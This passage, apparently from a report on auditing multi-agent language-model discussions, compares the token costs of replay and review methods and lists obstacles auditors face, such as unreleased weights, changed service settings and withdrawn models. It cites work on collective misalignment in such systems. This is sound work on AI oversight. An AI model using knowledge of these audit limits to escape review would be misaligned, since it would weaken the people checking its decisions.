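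Some of the steps use far fewer tokens than others. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, answering again alone used 4,469 tokens per question, including the first answers, compared with 7,019 for discussion with full reasoning. With POIROT, independent reviews and votes on the trading firm used 14 to 23 times as many tokens as the outside judge, while the version with sharing and questioning used about 80 to 110 times as many. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) tries to predict from the record alone which events matter most, so that an auditor can reserve replays for those.

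Some tests also need access that an auditor may not have. Reading a model's internal activity requires its weights, which companies rarely release for their best models. Replays through a commercial service may run under different settings from the original discussion, a problem that *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* acknowledges for one of its own models. Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can rerun the discussion. If people are likely to dispute a decision, it is better to run the solo controls when the decision is made than after a complaint.
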